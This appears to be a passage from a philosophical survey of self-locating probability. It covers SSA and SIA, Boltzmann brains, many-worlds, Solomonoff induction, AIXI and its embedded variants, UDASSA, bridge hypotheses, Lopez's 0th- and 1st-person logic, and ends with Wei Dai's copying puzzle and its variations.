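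*Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) connects this with the Duhem–Quine thesis, which says that scientists can always save a theory from a failed prediction by changing some other assumption. Bostrom insists that his problem is more radical, because "someone observes X" is completely irrelevant rather than just inconclusive. If we accept frameworks, we replace Bostrom's problem with the more familiar Duhem–Quine problem. Observations count as evidence again, but when a prediction fails we can blame either the theory or our assumption about where we are.

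Most cosmologists who make such assumptions choose the uniform distribution, in which every ξ_A is 1/N. In *Are We Typical?* (2007), Hartle and Srednicki accuse some of them of the selection fallacy of reasoning as if a physical process had picked us at random from a class of observers. Bostrom denies that SSA requires such a process. He compares SSA to the principle that one's credence in an outcome should match its known chance, which is also a rule about what to believe, not a claim about how the world works. This answers the objection that SSA assumes a physical selection process, but Adlam would still ask why rationality requires SSA.

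A uniform distribution also leaves open who belongs to the class. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) makes this point with an example of prisoners in cells: even if each prisoner should think every cell equally likely, that does not explain why the class should contain all the prisoners and nobody else. In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) propose that an agent should predict its observations as if it were drawn at random from the narrowest class they can define. That class contains everyone, at any moment, who believes exactly what the agent now believes about itself and its surroundings.

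The evidence is still informative with the narrow class, because the agent applies the class before reading the temperature. At that point the class includes both people about to read 2.7 K and people about to read 3.1 K, and the two theories imply different numbers of each.

Azhar and colleagues also count the members of the class across all the universes that a theory allows. In their example, a theory gives probability 1/3 to a universe with one person in your state, who will have a heart attack within a day. It gives probability 2/3 to a universe with two such people, one of whom will have a heart attack. Your probability of a heart attack is then

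(1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 3/5.

If you did not weight the universes by the number of people in your state, the answer would be 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Weighting them this way resembles SIA, but Azhar and colleagues do it only to work out the predictions of a single theory. They do not give a theory a higher prior probability for implying more observers, so they avoid the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion.

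### Boltzmann brains

Bostrom can neglect freak observers because he assumes that ordinary observers vastly outnumber them. In some cosmological theories, the reverse is true. Srednicki and Hartle describe a universe that begins with a Big Bang and eventually enters a phase of expansion that lasts forever. Throughout that phase, a conscious brain has a tiny probability of forming by chance in any given region. Since the phase never ends, infinitely many of these brains form, which physicists call Boltzmann brains. Only a tiny fraction of them have the same memories and experiences as you, but that is still infinitely many.

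To make the calculation easier, suppose that only finitely many observers have your exact evidence: one ordinary person and a million Boltzmann brains. If you think you are equally likely to be any of them, your credence that you are the ordinary person is about one in a million. But you believed in a universe with so many Boltzmann brains because of what you took to be telescopes and physics textbooks. If you are a Boltzmann brain, you have never seen either, so you no longer have that reason to believe that Boltzmann brains exist.

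Dogramaci and colleagues, following Elga, conclude that if you accept indifference, you can't believe both the cosmological theory and that you are an ordinary person. You can either believe that you are ordinary and reject the theory, however good the scientific evidence for it seems, or believe that you are massively hallucinating, perhaps because you are a lone lunatic and not a Boltzmann brain. The same applies to evidence that most people with your experiences live in computer simulations. Even if engineers seemed close to being able to keep large numbers of deluded brains in vats, an anti-sceptic who accepts indifference might have to predict that the technology would fail or that humanity would end first.

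Azhar and colleagues keep indifference and reject theories in which Boltzmann brains predominate. Srednicki and Hartle's account of such brains suggests a reason to reject these theories. A Boltzmann brain's next observation will almost certainly be disordered and inconsistent with its apparent past. If a theory implies that most observers in your position are Boltzmann brains, then under that theory you should expect your next observation to be disordered, and an orderly one is strong evidence against it.

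Srednicki and Hartle instead keep the theory and give up indifference. They propose a distribution that gives significant probability only to locations close enough to the Big Bang for ordinary observers to predominate. Together, the theory and this distribution predict an orderly future, and they argue that each successful prediction supports the assumption that we are atypical. They admit that we do not know whether we are Boltzmann brains. Orderly experience counts against combining indifference with a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains, but it does not show which of the two to abandon. A sceptic can add that some Boltzmann brains falsely remember a long series of successful predictions.

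Srednicki and Hartle accept typicality in some cases. When physicists measure a constant of nature, a few of the many copies of the experiment will give badly wrong results by chance. Srednicki and Hartle treat each copy as equally likely to be ours, because the copies are all in the same physical situation and there is no basis for preferring any of them.

### Favouring people who are not deceived

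In a 2026 draft, Dogramaci and colleagues examine in more detail the alternative to indifference, in which a person's initial credences favour undeceived centres over deceived centres in the same world. A discount factor between 0 and 1 represents the strength of this bias. If the factor is 0.1, each deceived centre gets a tenth of the credence of an undeceived one.

A mild bias has little effect on the sceptical problem. With one ordinary person, a million Boltzmann brains and a discount factor of 0.1, your credence that you are the ordinary person is only about one in 100,000. It passes 1/2 only when the factor is below one in a million, and reaches 0.99 when the factor is about one in a hundred million. Enough Boltzmann brains will overwhelm any nonzero factor. Dogramaci and colleagues set aside infinite populations.

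They find that the bias also causes problems in ordinary situations. Suppose you are about to open your eyes and know that you will seem to see a red wall. There is a 1% chance that trick lighting will make a wall of another colour look red. While your eyes are closed, you are not deceived on either possibility. Once you open them, you are deceived if the lighting is a trick, so the bias counts against that possibility. With a discount factor of 0.1 and a version of SIA that includes the bias, your credence in trick lighting falls from 1% to about 0.1%. You could predict this drop in advance and cause it just by opening your eyes. Beauty's credence in heads also shifts predictably if she answers 1/3, but her case involves memory loss or duplication, and this one involves neither.

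Discounting a person's whole life if they are deceived at any time in it would prevent the shift, but the credences would then stop matching known chances. In the draft's example, Harry and Sally wake with their eyes closed and with identical evidence. A fair coin will decide whether both die or both live. If they live, Harry will hallucinate a red room and Sally will see a real one. In the world where they live, the rule discounts Harry even before he hallucinates, because he will be deceived. With a discount factor of 0.1, the weights are 2 for the world in which they die and 1.1 for the world in which they live. Under this rule, Harry and Sally should each be about 65% confident that a fair coin will kill them.

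It is also hard to define "deceived". Someone who deliberately shines a red lamp on a white wall sees red but is not fooled, so a mismatch between experience and reality is not enough. Defining the deceived as people whose evidence makes very inaccurate credences rational would be circular, because the bias is supposed to determine which credences are rational. Dogramaci and colleagues have no general account of their own. They mention that one could discount everyone who lives late in the history of the universe, much as Srednicki and Hartle do, but they do not recommend it. Their results don't rescue indifference, but they show that favouring ordinary observers affects far more than the cases that motivate it.

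### Many-worlds quantum mechanics

The same problem arises in a single laboratory if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, because every possible result of a measurement then occurs in some branch. A physicist who sees one result learns only which branch she is in. Adlam argues that, given the relevance-limiting thesis, no experimental result can confirm many-worlds quantum mechanics over another theory on which that result is possible. She concludes that believing the interpretation is not rational, because if it were true, the experiments that led physicists to quantum mechanics would not have been evidence for quantum mechanics.

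For example, suppose two many-worlds theories disagree about an experiment with two possible results, up and down. Quantum mechanics gives each branch a weight, which physicists treat as the probability of the result in that branch. The first theory assigns a weight of 0.9 to up, and the second assigns it 0.1. Both imply that someone sees up and someone sees down, so an agent who follows Meacham's rule and starts with equal credence in the theories stays at 1/2 whatever she sees. FNC fails too, because each branch contains someone with her memories.

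If only one outcome occurs on the rival theory, Meacham's rule favours many worlds whatever the agent sees, just as it favoured his worlds full of brains in vats. Suppose the rival theory gives up a chance of 0.1 and down a chance of 0.9. If the agent's credence in many worlds starts at 1/2, it rises to 0.91 if she sees up and to 0.53 if she sees down, so the experiment does not really test many worlds, because every possible result supports it.

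The philosopher Hilary Greaves proposes a rule, Extended Conditionalization, that gives each branch a share of its world's credence equal to its weight. The agent then removes the branches that do not match her observation and rescales the rest. If she sees up, her credence in the first of the two many-worlds theories rises from 1/2 to 0.9, as it would if the weights were ordinary chances. Greaves's rule works much like a xerographic distribution over branches, except that the physical theory supplies the numbers. Adlam objects that the rule, like Elga's method, can raise an agent's credence in a world merely because that world comes to contain more copies of her.

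Choosing another interpretation may not avoid the issue. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, argues that physicists' current version of quantum mechanics makes sense only in many-worlds terms, and that no alternative yet reproduces all its successful predictions. If he is right, Adlam's argument threatens confidence in quantum mechanics itself. One could equally treat that as a reason to reject the relevance-limiting thesis.

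### What observation can settle

Some discoveries would make these disagreements less important. If the universe is finite and not vastly larger than the part we see, SSA, SIA, FNC and Meacham's rule all favour the 2.7 K theory by about a billion to one. If Boltzmann brains are rare, a person can be indifferent between locations and still be confident of being an ordinary observer.

We cannot see beyond the observable universe, so we would have to infer the whole universe's size and contents from a physical theory. Our evidence supports that theory only if observations still count as evidence in a very large universe. Bostrom notes that if theories of very large universes were untestable, our present evidence for them might no longer count.

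You also cannot tell by observation which of several exact duplicates you are, because they all have the same evidence. A later observation may distinguish them, but you already need a probability distribution over the duplicates to predict how likely each result is. The choice between indifference and bias therefore depends on philosophical argument.

Azhar and colleagues argue that, if the theory is correct, indifference maximises the expected fraction of observers who make correct predictions. If a million Boltzmann brains and one ordinary person all believe that they are Boltzmann brains, only the ordinary person is wrong. But someone who wants to know her own situation need not try to maximise the number of her duplicates who are right.

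An infinite universe adds a mathematical difficulty, because "half of the observers" has no clear meaning when there are infinitely many. Cosmologists call the problem of defining such fractions the measure problem. Srednicki and Hartle point out that a solution would make a uniform distribution well defined in an infinite universe, but not show that it is the right distribution to use.

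## Models that start from the agent's own stream of observations

Under all the rules so far, the agent starts with possible worlds and then considers where in them it might be. Another tradition in the theory of artificial intelligence starts with hypotheses that each predict the agent's own inputs. All the evidence is then indexical, because the agent learns only what its latest input was. An absolute sentence such as "there are three robots" is not a hypothesis of this kind, although a hypothesis may imply it.

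### Predicting a stream of bits

The basic method is Solomonoff induction, which treats the agent's inputs as a sequence of bits output by a random program. Coin tosses determine each bit of the program, which runs on a universal computer, one that can run any program. A given program of L bits has probability 1/2^L, so shorter programs are more likely. The prior probability of a stream is the probability that the computer outputs it, and each new bit eliminates the programs that would have output the other bit. If only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, the shorter has four times the weight. If their next bits differ, the agent expects the shorter program's bit with probability 4/5.

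No real computer could do the full calculation. But if a computable process generates the stream, even a partly random one, the method's probabilities for the next bit almost certainly converge to the true ones. Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, gives the example of a stream of only ones. After n ones, the method's probability that the next bit is a zero is usually of the order of 1/n.

This approach avoids the clock-watcher's trouble with conditioning. An agent that numbers its inputs records that input 540 was a clock reading 9:00, which is still true at 9:01. But the agent must keep its whole history. Sleeping Beauty has lost part of hers and does not know how many inputs she has had.

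AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward. AIXI gives simpler programs more weight, updates the weights as it receives percepts, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, like Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite how it chooses. Even without this assumption, it could not represent itself correctly, because its choices are harder to compute than any environment it considers. In this sense AIXI is outside its world, even though it learns only about its own inputs.

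### A world and a place to read it

Suppose a robot in world D has recorded a long stream of inputs. One program that outputs this stream simulates the whole of D and then copies out what reaches that robot's sensor. A simulation of D alone would not do, because D contains three sensors, possibly with three different streams. The program also has to specify where to read. If the description of the world takes W bits and the location takes ℓ bits, the program has weight

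1/2^(W + ℓ).

These programs resemble centred worlds. Given the stream, a world's weight is 1/2^W times the sum of 1/2^ℓ over every location in that world where the stream occurs. This sum has the same role as P(I observe X | w), for which SSA and SIA give different formulas.

The proposal to use such weights for self-location is called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed it on an internet mailing list. Finney (2005) stated it for the same list in *UD + ASSA*. UDASSA applies to observer-moments, so it can handle Beauty's separate wakings. *Summary of UDASSA*, a fuller statement, adds that exact copies count because each provides another way to output the same experience.

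For example, suppose two worlds each take 500 bits to describe, and your present experience occurs once in each. Locating it takes 20 bits in the first world and 30 in the second. The programs are therefore 520 and 530 bits long, so the first has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the second, and your credence in the first world should be about 99.9%. The two worlds would have equal weight if the second contained 1,024 copies of you, each taking 30 bits to locate. If both locations were in one world, you would be 1,024 times more likely to be at the 20-bit location, although the two copies have identical experiences.

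This unequal treatment is useful in an infinite universe. If no location code is the beginning of another, the weights of all the locations in a world sum to at most 1, even if there are infinitely many. An agent can therefore have well-defined credences about which of infinitely many copies it is, which a uniform distribution cannot provide. The limit also weakens the presumptuous philosopher's argument, because a world with a trillion times as many observers need not get a trillion times the weight. Some supporters hope that the unequal weights also deal with Boltzmann brains, since picking out one chance brain in an immense stretch of space and time should take many bits, whereas a short description might locate an observer on a planet. This would resemble Srednicki and Hartle's preference for locations near the Big Bang, but code length would justify the preference.

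### The choice of location code

The answers depend on how the program specifies a location. We can compare three ways of finding a robot that sees red, assuming C and D take equally many bits to describe.

| How the program finds the robot | Total weight of locations in C | Total weight in D | Credence in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every robot costs two bits | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| It picks one of the world's robots at random | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
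| Robot number n costs n bits | 1/2 | 7/8 | 7/11 |

The first code matches SIA and the second matches SSA. The third gives about 0.64, which would rise only to 2/3 if D contained infinitely many robots. The third code can give strange results even for A and B, because they depend on which robots the light falls on. If it falls on robot one in A and on robots two and three in B, the weights are 1/2 and 3/8, so seeing red lowers a robot's credence in B from 1/2 to 3/7. If it falls on robot three in A and on robots one and two in B, seeing red raises that credence to 6/7.

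UDASSA's answer is supposed to come from the shortest programs, but nobody knows what these are, and they depend on the choice of universal computer. Changing the computer changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. Theorists usually ignore such constants because a long stream of evidence eventually outweighs them. But the constant never becomes negligible when comparing copies with the same stream, because they have the same evidence for as long as they remain copies, and a one-bit difference in program length doubles the odds between them.

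It is also hard to see why code length should bear on who one is. Suppose Beauty wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of any other waking, and room 2 takes one more bit to specify. Her credence that she is in room 1 should then be 2/3. She should accept a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $50 in room 2, because her expected gain is $3.33. But she has the same reason to accept it at both wakings, so she is certain to lose $20 in total. The waking in room 2 is just as real as the one in room 1, and she has the same experiences in both. A supporter can say that the weights measure how much the agent cares about each copy, as Adlam says of bets among duplicates. That removes the puzzle about belief, but the weights are then no longer credences, and it is not obvious why anyone should care less about a person whose room takes more bits to specify.

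Milder penalties for longer codes would bring UDASSA closer to SIA, which treats copies equally. They would also bring back the presumptuous philosopher problem, which the penalties were meant to limit.

A related dispute concerns a simulated mind on a computer whose circuits are two atoms thick. Some supporters give this mind twice the weight of one on a computer one atom thick, because a program could read the mind from either layer. On this view, the mind should pay to stop anyone from thinning its circuits, although it would notice no difference. If the program instead finds the computer once and follows it through time, thinning the circuits hardly changes the program's length. Both conclusions rest on guesses about the shortest program.

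The division into a world and a location is a conjecture. *Summary of UDASSA* expresses only a strong suspicion that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that describes the world and one that locates the observer in it. The shortest program might use the same bits for both tasks, in which case one could not compare locations while holding the world fixed. If the world-program is written in the language of physics, a rule for copying out the history of some particle would seem shorter than a rule for finding a human being's experiences, so the approach does not seem to explain why anyone is an observer rather than a particle. SSA and SIA do not explain this either, but they do not claim to derive who one is from a distribution over all programs.

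The prior also excludes some worlds. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, warned that an AI programmed with it would never believe in a non-computable phenomenon, whatever it observed. He still thought UDASSA, though flawed, could be a step toward a more general account of rationality. He later abandoned UDASSA for an updateless decision theory.

### Expecting an observation without a world

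UDASSA assigns weights to moments of experience but does not link the moments that make up one person's life. Suppose someone copies you, and then copies the copy. UDASSA assigns a weight to each of the three people who result, but it does not determine whether you should have expected to remain the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3.

For Müller this is the central question. He imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and run him in a simulation, and who asks whether he will really wake up there. His doctor replies that there is a human being now and there will later be a computer simulating him, and that there is nothing else to be uncertain about. The simulated person will say that he has woken up, but he would say so either way. Müller agrees with Adlam that facts about the world do not settle purely self-locating questions like this one. But he thinks it absurd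 that nothing can be said about what the patient should expect, since the patient can undergo the procedure and find out.

Müller therefore drops the assumption that an agent is fundamentally part of an external world. In his view, called algorithmic idealism, an agent at a given moment is an informational pattern, and the chance that it will turn into another pattern is the probability that a universal method of induction would assign. In his simplest model, the pattern is a finite string of bits, and Solomonoff induction gives the chance of each next bit. If a universe contains one ordinary brain and a million Boltzmann brains with the same pattern, the agent is the pattern they all share, rather than one of the brains, unsure which.

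Müller holds that the chance of each observation depends only on the pattern, so the number of Boltzmann brains does not affect it. This is his answer to the possible objection that the next observation will show which brain the agent was all along. Induction favours the continuation of past regularities, so the agent should expect its ordinary life on a planet to go on.

Müller supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose someone encodes the present state of the Earth, including its fossils, libraries and astronomical photographs, as a string of bits accurate to a billionth of a metre. Scientists with unlimited computing power could work out the laws of physics from the string and predict the Earth's next state. Solomonoff induction should eventually predict it as well as they do, if the process is computable. An agent will therefore usually seem to live in a world with simple laws,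 and physics is a good summary of what it should expect. Müller accepts that different agents need not share one world.

On this account, if the pattern of a robot that sees red occurs in both C and D, there is no further question about which one the robot is in. Our orderly experience fits this theory, ordinary physics, and Srednicki and Hartle's framework equally well. The theories make different predictions in cases such as the patient's, where only the patient could observe the result. In the simple model, each pattern also contains a full record of the earlier ones. Müller calls this unrealistic, and it leaves out the memory loss that makes Beauty's case difficult.

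### Perspective as a starting point

Supporters of perspective-based reasoning also refuse to assign probabilities to locations, but they do not give up the external world. They treat a perspective as an axiom, a starting point for reasoning that cannot be analysed further. The possible answers to "Which person am I?" and "Is today Monday?" then have no probabilities, and there is no reference class for "I" or "now". Supporters also forbid changing perspective mid-argument, just as one may not mix theorems from two axiom systems. They reach the double-halfer answer to Sleeping Beauty and reject the Doomsday Argument. They see AIXI's separation of agent from environment as the same idea, and think theorists have dismissed it too quickly.

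People with the same information can then disagree. Neal's Prince can tell Beauty everything he knows and still hold a different credence in heads from hers, because he reasons from his own perspective. Supporters accept this disagreement as a consequence that every halfer must accept, though it means their approach fails Neal's companion test.

An embedded agent also has practical reasons to analyse its own perspective. Suppose a technician may have crossed the cables of two robots, so that each receives the other's camera feed. A robot that sees a red light has to consider which camera its input comes from before it can infer where the light is. It cannot do this if it treats its point of view as a given. Wyeth and Hutter similarly say that a general AI should presumably know that its computations happen inside the universe and obey the laws of physics.

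### Predicting one's own actions

Wyeth and Hutter test the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world. AIXI predicts only percepts and takes its actions as given. Their variant, joint AIXI, treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and applies Solomonoff's distribution to the whole sequence, so that the same laws can explain both. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI predicts the next percept conditional on its history and that action. This gives more weight to hypotheses that assigned the action a higher probability, so the agent's own choice becomes evidence about the rest of the world.

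Theorists had generally assumed, without proof, that this design would fail. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail even in the simplest environment, where each percept copies the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept does not converge to 1, and its probability for the whole run of percepts falls towards 0. AIXI's own distribution keeps the probability of the whole run above a fixed positive number, whatever the actions are.

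The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and no computable rule could generate a sequence of actions that defeats joint AIXI in this way. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. Because some programs stop producing output, the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. If one rescales them to add up to 1, the predictor does learn every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops producing percepts, whatever the actions are. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem.

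Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture of hypotheses that predict both actions and percepts but are reweighted only by how well they predict percepts. This mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's distribution gives it, so it avoids the failure above.

A deeper difficulty is that none of Joint AIXI's hypotheses correctly describes Joint AIXI itself. It considers a class of programs whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, and its own planning falls outside that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) constructs a larger class that does include the agent. The agent holds beliefs about "universes", which specify the probabilities of its actions as well as its percepts, and it updates on both. A universe may also contain other agents that are trying to predict the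 agent.

Suppose a robot thinks two universes are equally likely. In one, all robots of its design turn towards the light; in the other, they all turn away. When the robot finds itself turning towards the light, it becomes certain that the others do too. An agent that updates only on percepts would keep assigning each universe a probability of 1/2 until it saw another robot move.

A larger class of hypotheses creates a circularity, because the agent's predictions depend on hypotheses about agents that make those same predictions. Meulemans and colleagues resolve this with an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult to learn whether, after a given history, the probability that the next bit is 1 exceeds p. This probability comes from the mixture of all programs that can consult the oracle. When it equals p exactly, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents contradictions.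 They prove that such an oracle exists for every suitable simplicity prior. If the true universe is one of those programs, the agent's predictions almost certainly converge to the truth about the whole future of its actions and percepts, not just the next step.

All agents that use this oracle must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The reflective oracle, an older device, avoids both restrictions but can distort the probabilities of programs that never halt.

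Agents can also keep some false beliefs after they converge. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind, if their priors allow for the true universe, approach an equilibrium in which each acts optimally given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. They also prove that any set of deterministic policies can form such an equilibrium if the agents hold suitable beliefs. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a different action would be catastrophic never tries it, and so never discovers the mistake.

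### From predictions to beliefs about the world

Each "universe" in Meulemans and colleagues' formalism gives probabilities for one agent's history from that agent's point of view, although the name suggests a description of the whole world. A world with three robots yields three such histories, and a hypothesis still has to determine which of them is the agent's own.

The convergence theorems do not fill this gap. Suppose the robots in C and D only ever see red. A program that simulates C and reads off the observations of its only robot makes the same predictions as one that simulates D and reads off those of any of its three. No later input can change the ratio between the programs' weights, so the agent's credence in D permanently depends on its prior. The agent can predict perfectly without gaining any grounds for choosing between SSA and SIA. If the robots can look around and count one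 another, the programs make different predictions, and the agent soon learns which world it is in.

UDASSA gives a definite credence in D once a computer and a location code are fixed. It works like the centred conditionalization that Meacham rejected, with priors that come from code lengths, and so it violates the relevance-limiting thesis. Under the third code in the table, a robot that sees red has a credence of 7/11 in D. If it then learns that it is robot number one, C and D each keep a weight of 1/2, and its credence in D falls to 1/2, even though it has learned only where it is. UDASSA therefore answers the question about the world, but its figures are no better supported than the code that produced them.

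AIXI and its embedded relatives often don't need to know which features of the program that predicts their percepts represent which things in the world, because their reward is part of those percepts. An agent that wants every robot to have light does need to know which features represent robots and light, because it cares about sensors whose signals it never receives. The program doesn't label these features. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* notes a further problem. A world with simple laws is not a simple environment for an agent like AIXI, because the environment also includes rules that connect physical events to the agent's inputs. These rules are called bridge hypotheses, and in a model built from input streams they are mixed in with everything else the program does.

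## Models that describe the world and add a bridge to the agent

Another design uses two separate hypotheses. One describes the world from outside, in absolute sentences such as "there are three robots, and light falls on two of them". The other, called a bridge hypothesis, connects that world to the agent's observations. The agent tests both hypotheses together against what it observes.

Demski and Garrabrant use the term "naturalized induction" for the problem of learning world-models that include oneself. In AIXI's hypotheses, the environment has a slot that the agent fits into. They imagine an agent that instead keeps what it knows about itself from introspection separate from its hypotheses about the universe, and connects the two with a separate "bridging hypothesis". It needs this bridge because introspection gives it things like colours, while its hypotheses about the universe are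 about things like particles.

### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, explains the idea with an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees a sequence of colours. They come in groups of four:

- cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta
- cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow
- cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta
- cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow

Cai supposes that it is the black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid. Each tile is black, white or grey and changes according to fixed laws. Cai also supposes that each group of colours shows the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen.

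| Hypothesis | Bridge | Laws of the grid | Next four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bridge | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, with one further rule and two exceptions | Cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta |
| Simple physics | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades | Cyan, magenta, cyan, magenta |

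The hypotheses make different predictions about what Cai will see to the west, so Cai can use its next observation to decide between them. But Cai cannot judge the laws by their simplicity alone, because it can always simplify them by complicating the bridge. With no limit on the complexity of bridges, you could claim that the universe is a single apricot and that each of its atoms has its own bridge to some part of your experience. But if bridges had to be as simple as possible, you would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like your mental states.

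Bensinger also argues against giving an artificial agent a bridge that it can never revise. Its designers do not know for certain how its perceptions arise from physics, and preventing the agent from revising its bridge does not remove that uncertainty. An agent whose hardware may change has even more reason to keep testing its bridge hypotheses. This also applies to bridge hypotheses about introspection. An agent that senses how much memory it is using can infer the absolute fact that the universe contains a copy of it with at least that much memory.

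Much of what a bridge hypothesis covers is ordinary physical fact. Suppose the robot whose camera cable may be crossed with another robot's thinks there is a 1/10 chance that the cables are crossed. It knows that red light is falling on one of the two cameras and thinks each is equally likely. When it sees red, its credence that the light is on its own camera rises from 1/2 to 9/10. Crossed and uncrossed cables belong to different possible worlds, so the robot could check whether the cables are crossed by covering its own camera.

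Other bridges differ only in which part of the same world they connect to the agent. If two robots have the same wiring and inputs, "my input comes from robot one's sensor" and "my input comes from robot two's sensor" fit the physical facts equally well. Adlam would call this uncertainty purely self-locating. An agent with bridge hypotheses still needs a way to divide its credence between them that the physics does not supply.

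Demski and Garrabrant doubt whether an agent should have this structure. They note that we do not imagine babies learning this way, and that each hypothesis describes the world as if from outside, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel called a view from nowhere. The point about babies shows at most that human minds develop differently. The second objection matters more, because Lewis's two gods had such a view and still did not know which god they were. A bridge hypothesis supplies this missing information, but only by adding an indexical sentence to an otherwise absolute theory.

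### Pointing to a part of the model

A bridge hypothesis has to point to something in the world-model. The difficulty of doing this is sometimes called the indexing problem, and it arises whenever data arrive without any indication of which part of the model they describe. For example, someone you hired to study a machine may report that X is 2 when your model has no X. A database may have a "date" field that could be the day a document was signed or the day it was delivered. People usually avoid the problem by agreeing on names. When the names are misleading, they can model the process that produced the data, which takes longer.

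An embedded agent also cannot list every variable in a world much larger than itself, so it must store the world in compressed form, as a short program can represent a long computation. For example, a program can compute the factorial of n by calling itself on n − 1, then on n − 2, and so on. Its text contains this step only once, however many times the computer runs it.

Suppose the agent does not know n but learns that one of these calls returned 24. That call must have computed the factorial of 4. If the call was twelve levels down, n is 16. If the agent knows only that the call was between ten and twenty levels down, n could be anything from 14 to 24. What the agent learns about the whole computation therefore depends on where it thinks the number came from. To reason this way, the agent must refer to levels that its stored model never lists separately. One unfinished proposal is to write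 an equation with the compressed model on one side and, on the other, a similarly shaped structure filled in only where there are data.

### 0th-person and 1st-person logic

In *0th Person and 1st Person Logic*, Lopez proposes that an embedded agent use two interpretations of ordinary logic, one for absolute sentences and one for indexical sentences about its own sensors.

| | 0th-person logic | 1st-person logic |
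|---|---|---|
| What a sentence picks out | A set of worlds | A set of experiences |
| Possible verdicts | True or False | Here or Absent |
| Who must agree on the verdict | Every reasoner in the same world | Only the reasoner making the judgement |
| Example | "Some robot's sensor sees red" | "My sensor sees red" |

An experience, in this sense, is one complete combination of sensor values, so even a simple robot has experiences. The usual rules of logic and probability apply within each interpretation. A robot needs 1st-person logic to reason about its sensors. It needs 0th-person logic to communicate with other robots and keep records its later self can use, because it may judge "my sensor sees red" to be Here now and Absent a minute later.

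The robot also has to convert between the two. Lopez calls the conversion from a model of the world to experiences SENSATIONS, and the conversion from an experience to a sentence about the world REALIZATION. The robot adds this sentence to its theory of the world as a new axiom. Lopez expects the two conversions to be adjoint functors, which she takes to be category theory's description of the best way to translate between different types of thing. She has not formalised the conversions, and she stresses that the translation is imperfect.

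Without a definition of REALIZATION, we cannot say what a robot should learn about the world when it sees red. The most obvious definition turns "my sensor sees red" into "some robot's sensor sees red". That sentence is true in all four worlds of the robot examples, so learning it would not favour B over A. The conversion loses nothing in a special case imagined by a reader, where all the robots' sensors come on whenever any of them detects red. "My sensor is on" is then Here for every robot exactly when "some robot has detected red" is True.

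Lopez speculates that both popular answers to Sleeping Beauty are correct. On her account, 1/2 is the 0th-person probability that the coin landed heads, and 1/3 is the 1st-person probability that Beauty's sensors will detect the heads side. The two answers do not conflict because they are probabilities of different sentences. But if Beauty's credence that the coin landed heads is still 1/2 after she wakes, then waking has not changed her opinion about the world, which Elga disputes.

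Another reader asked why a single ordinary logic with a variable X for "which agent am I" would not be enough. Lopez replied that a robot cannot give X a value if it does not know which agent it is, and that "there is an X whose sensor sees red" only means that some robot sees red. She added that the proposal almost works if one interprets True and False slightly differently.

That is a large concession, because if the robot leaves X without a fixed value and evaluates the sentence for each robot in each world, it gets a set of centred worlds. "Here" then means "true at my centre". Centred worlds can also represent mixed sentences such as "I am in world B and my sensor sees red", which pick out neither a set of worlds nor a set of experiences. A third reader found the same difficulty with "I will see red", which connects the present reasoner to a future observer whose existence is a fact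 about the external world. Lopez accepts that a fuller account may have to combine worlds and experiences. Her division is still useful to someone building a robot, since a robot can read its sensor values but not which centre it occupies.

### Wei Dai's copying puzzle

In the comments on *0th Person and 1st Person Logic*, Dai asked about sentences concerning future experience and offered one of his old puzzles as a test. At time 1, someone copies you. The original sees the letter O and the copy sees C. At time 2, someone copies the copy. The original now sees OO, the first copy sees CO and the new copy sees CC. At time 0, what is the probability that you will see each of these?

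Lopez gives the robot an extra sensor that stores its previous experience. The robot predicts what it will see next by searching its model of the world for observers who remember its present experience and treating them as equally likely. Two observers at time 1 remember time 0, so O and C each have probability 1/2. Only one observer at time 2 remembers seeing O, so OO also has probability 1/2. Two remember seeing C, so CO and CC each have probability 1/4. Lopez notes that her framework does not require equal weights.

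Dai replied with three variations, to which the same method gives different answers.

| Set-up | O | C | OO | CO | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Both copies made at time 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Nobody sees a letter at time 1 | – | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 999 copies made at time 1, and all but one deleted after seeing C | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |

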